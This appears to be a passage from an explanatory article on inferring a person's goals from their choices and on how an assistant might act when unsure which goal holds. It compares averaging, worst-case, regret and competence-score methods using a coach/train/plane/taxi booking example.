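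Without a fixed scale, the observer can instead express the weaker expert's shortfall as a competence score. Suppose there is a third action C, worse than the other two, and the weaker expert scores at least 0.9 from the worst-case zero. B must then be at least 90% of the way from C to A in utility, which restricts the possible preferences. However, the restriction depends on the choice of zero. With a random zero, the same score would require B to be at least 97% of the way from C to A.

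### Acting when several goals remain

A helper may still have to act with several candidates left. One option is to maximize their average, as Ghosal and colleagues did in their simulations, weighting each candidate by its probability. A more cautious helper might choose the policy that does best under the least favourable candidate. Both methods compare utilities across goals, but a competence test doesn't put those utilities on a common scale, because a utility function that passes would also pass if multiplied by 60.

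Suppose an assistant is booking a trip for someone who wants either to save money or to save time.

| | Coach | Train | Plane | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £20 | £50 | £140 | £620 |
| Hours | 10 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The coach has the lowest total if the assistant adds pounds and hours, but the plane does if it adds pounds and minutes. The worst-case method also depends on the choice of units, and adding a constant to one of the utility functions can change which goal counts as the least favourable. Choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret removes the effect of the constant, but the choice of units still matters.

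Converting each goal to competence scores removes both, but the assistant again needs a zero point. Each cell in the next table gives the mean of the two scores, followed by the lower score.

| Zero point | Coach | Train | Plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst option, no taxi available | 0.50, 0 | 0.73, 0.71 | 0.50, 0 |
| Worst option, taxi available | 0.50, 0 | 0.83, 0.71 | 0.90, 0.80 |
| Random option, taxi available | −0.40, −1.80 | 0.52, 0.20 | 0.68, 0.36 |
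| Default (the train), taxi available | −0.75, −2.50 | 0, 0 | −1, −3 |

With a worst-case or random zero, the train wins if the taxi is not an option. Adding the taxi makes the plane win, even though nobody would book the taxi, because it is so expensive that the plane looks cheap by comparison. If the traveller normally takes the train and the assistant uses that default as the zero, the train wins again.

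If the default policy is the zero point, keeping it scores 0 under every goal, so the worst-case method never chooses a policy that does worse than the default under any goal. However, the helper often changes nothing, because here every alternative to the train is either more expensive or slower.

If an observer assumes Boltzmann rationality with β fixed at 1, the agent's choices determine the size of each utility difference, but that size measures how consistently the agent chooses, which can differ from how much it cares. A difference of 1 means that the agent picks the better option 73% of the time. Someone who always buys the same brand of tea but hesitates over which job to take would therefore appear to care more about the tea than the job.
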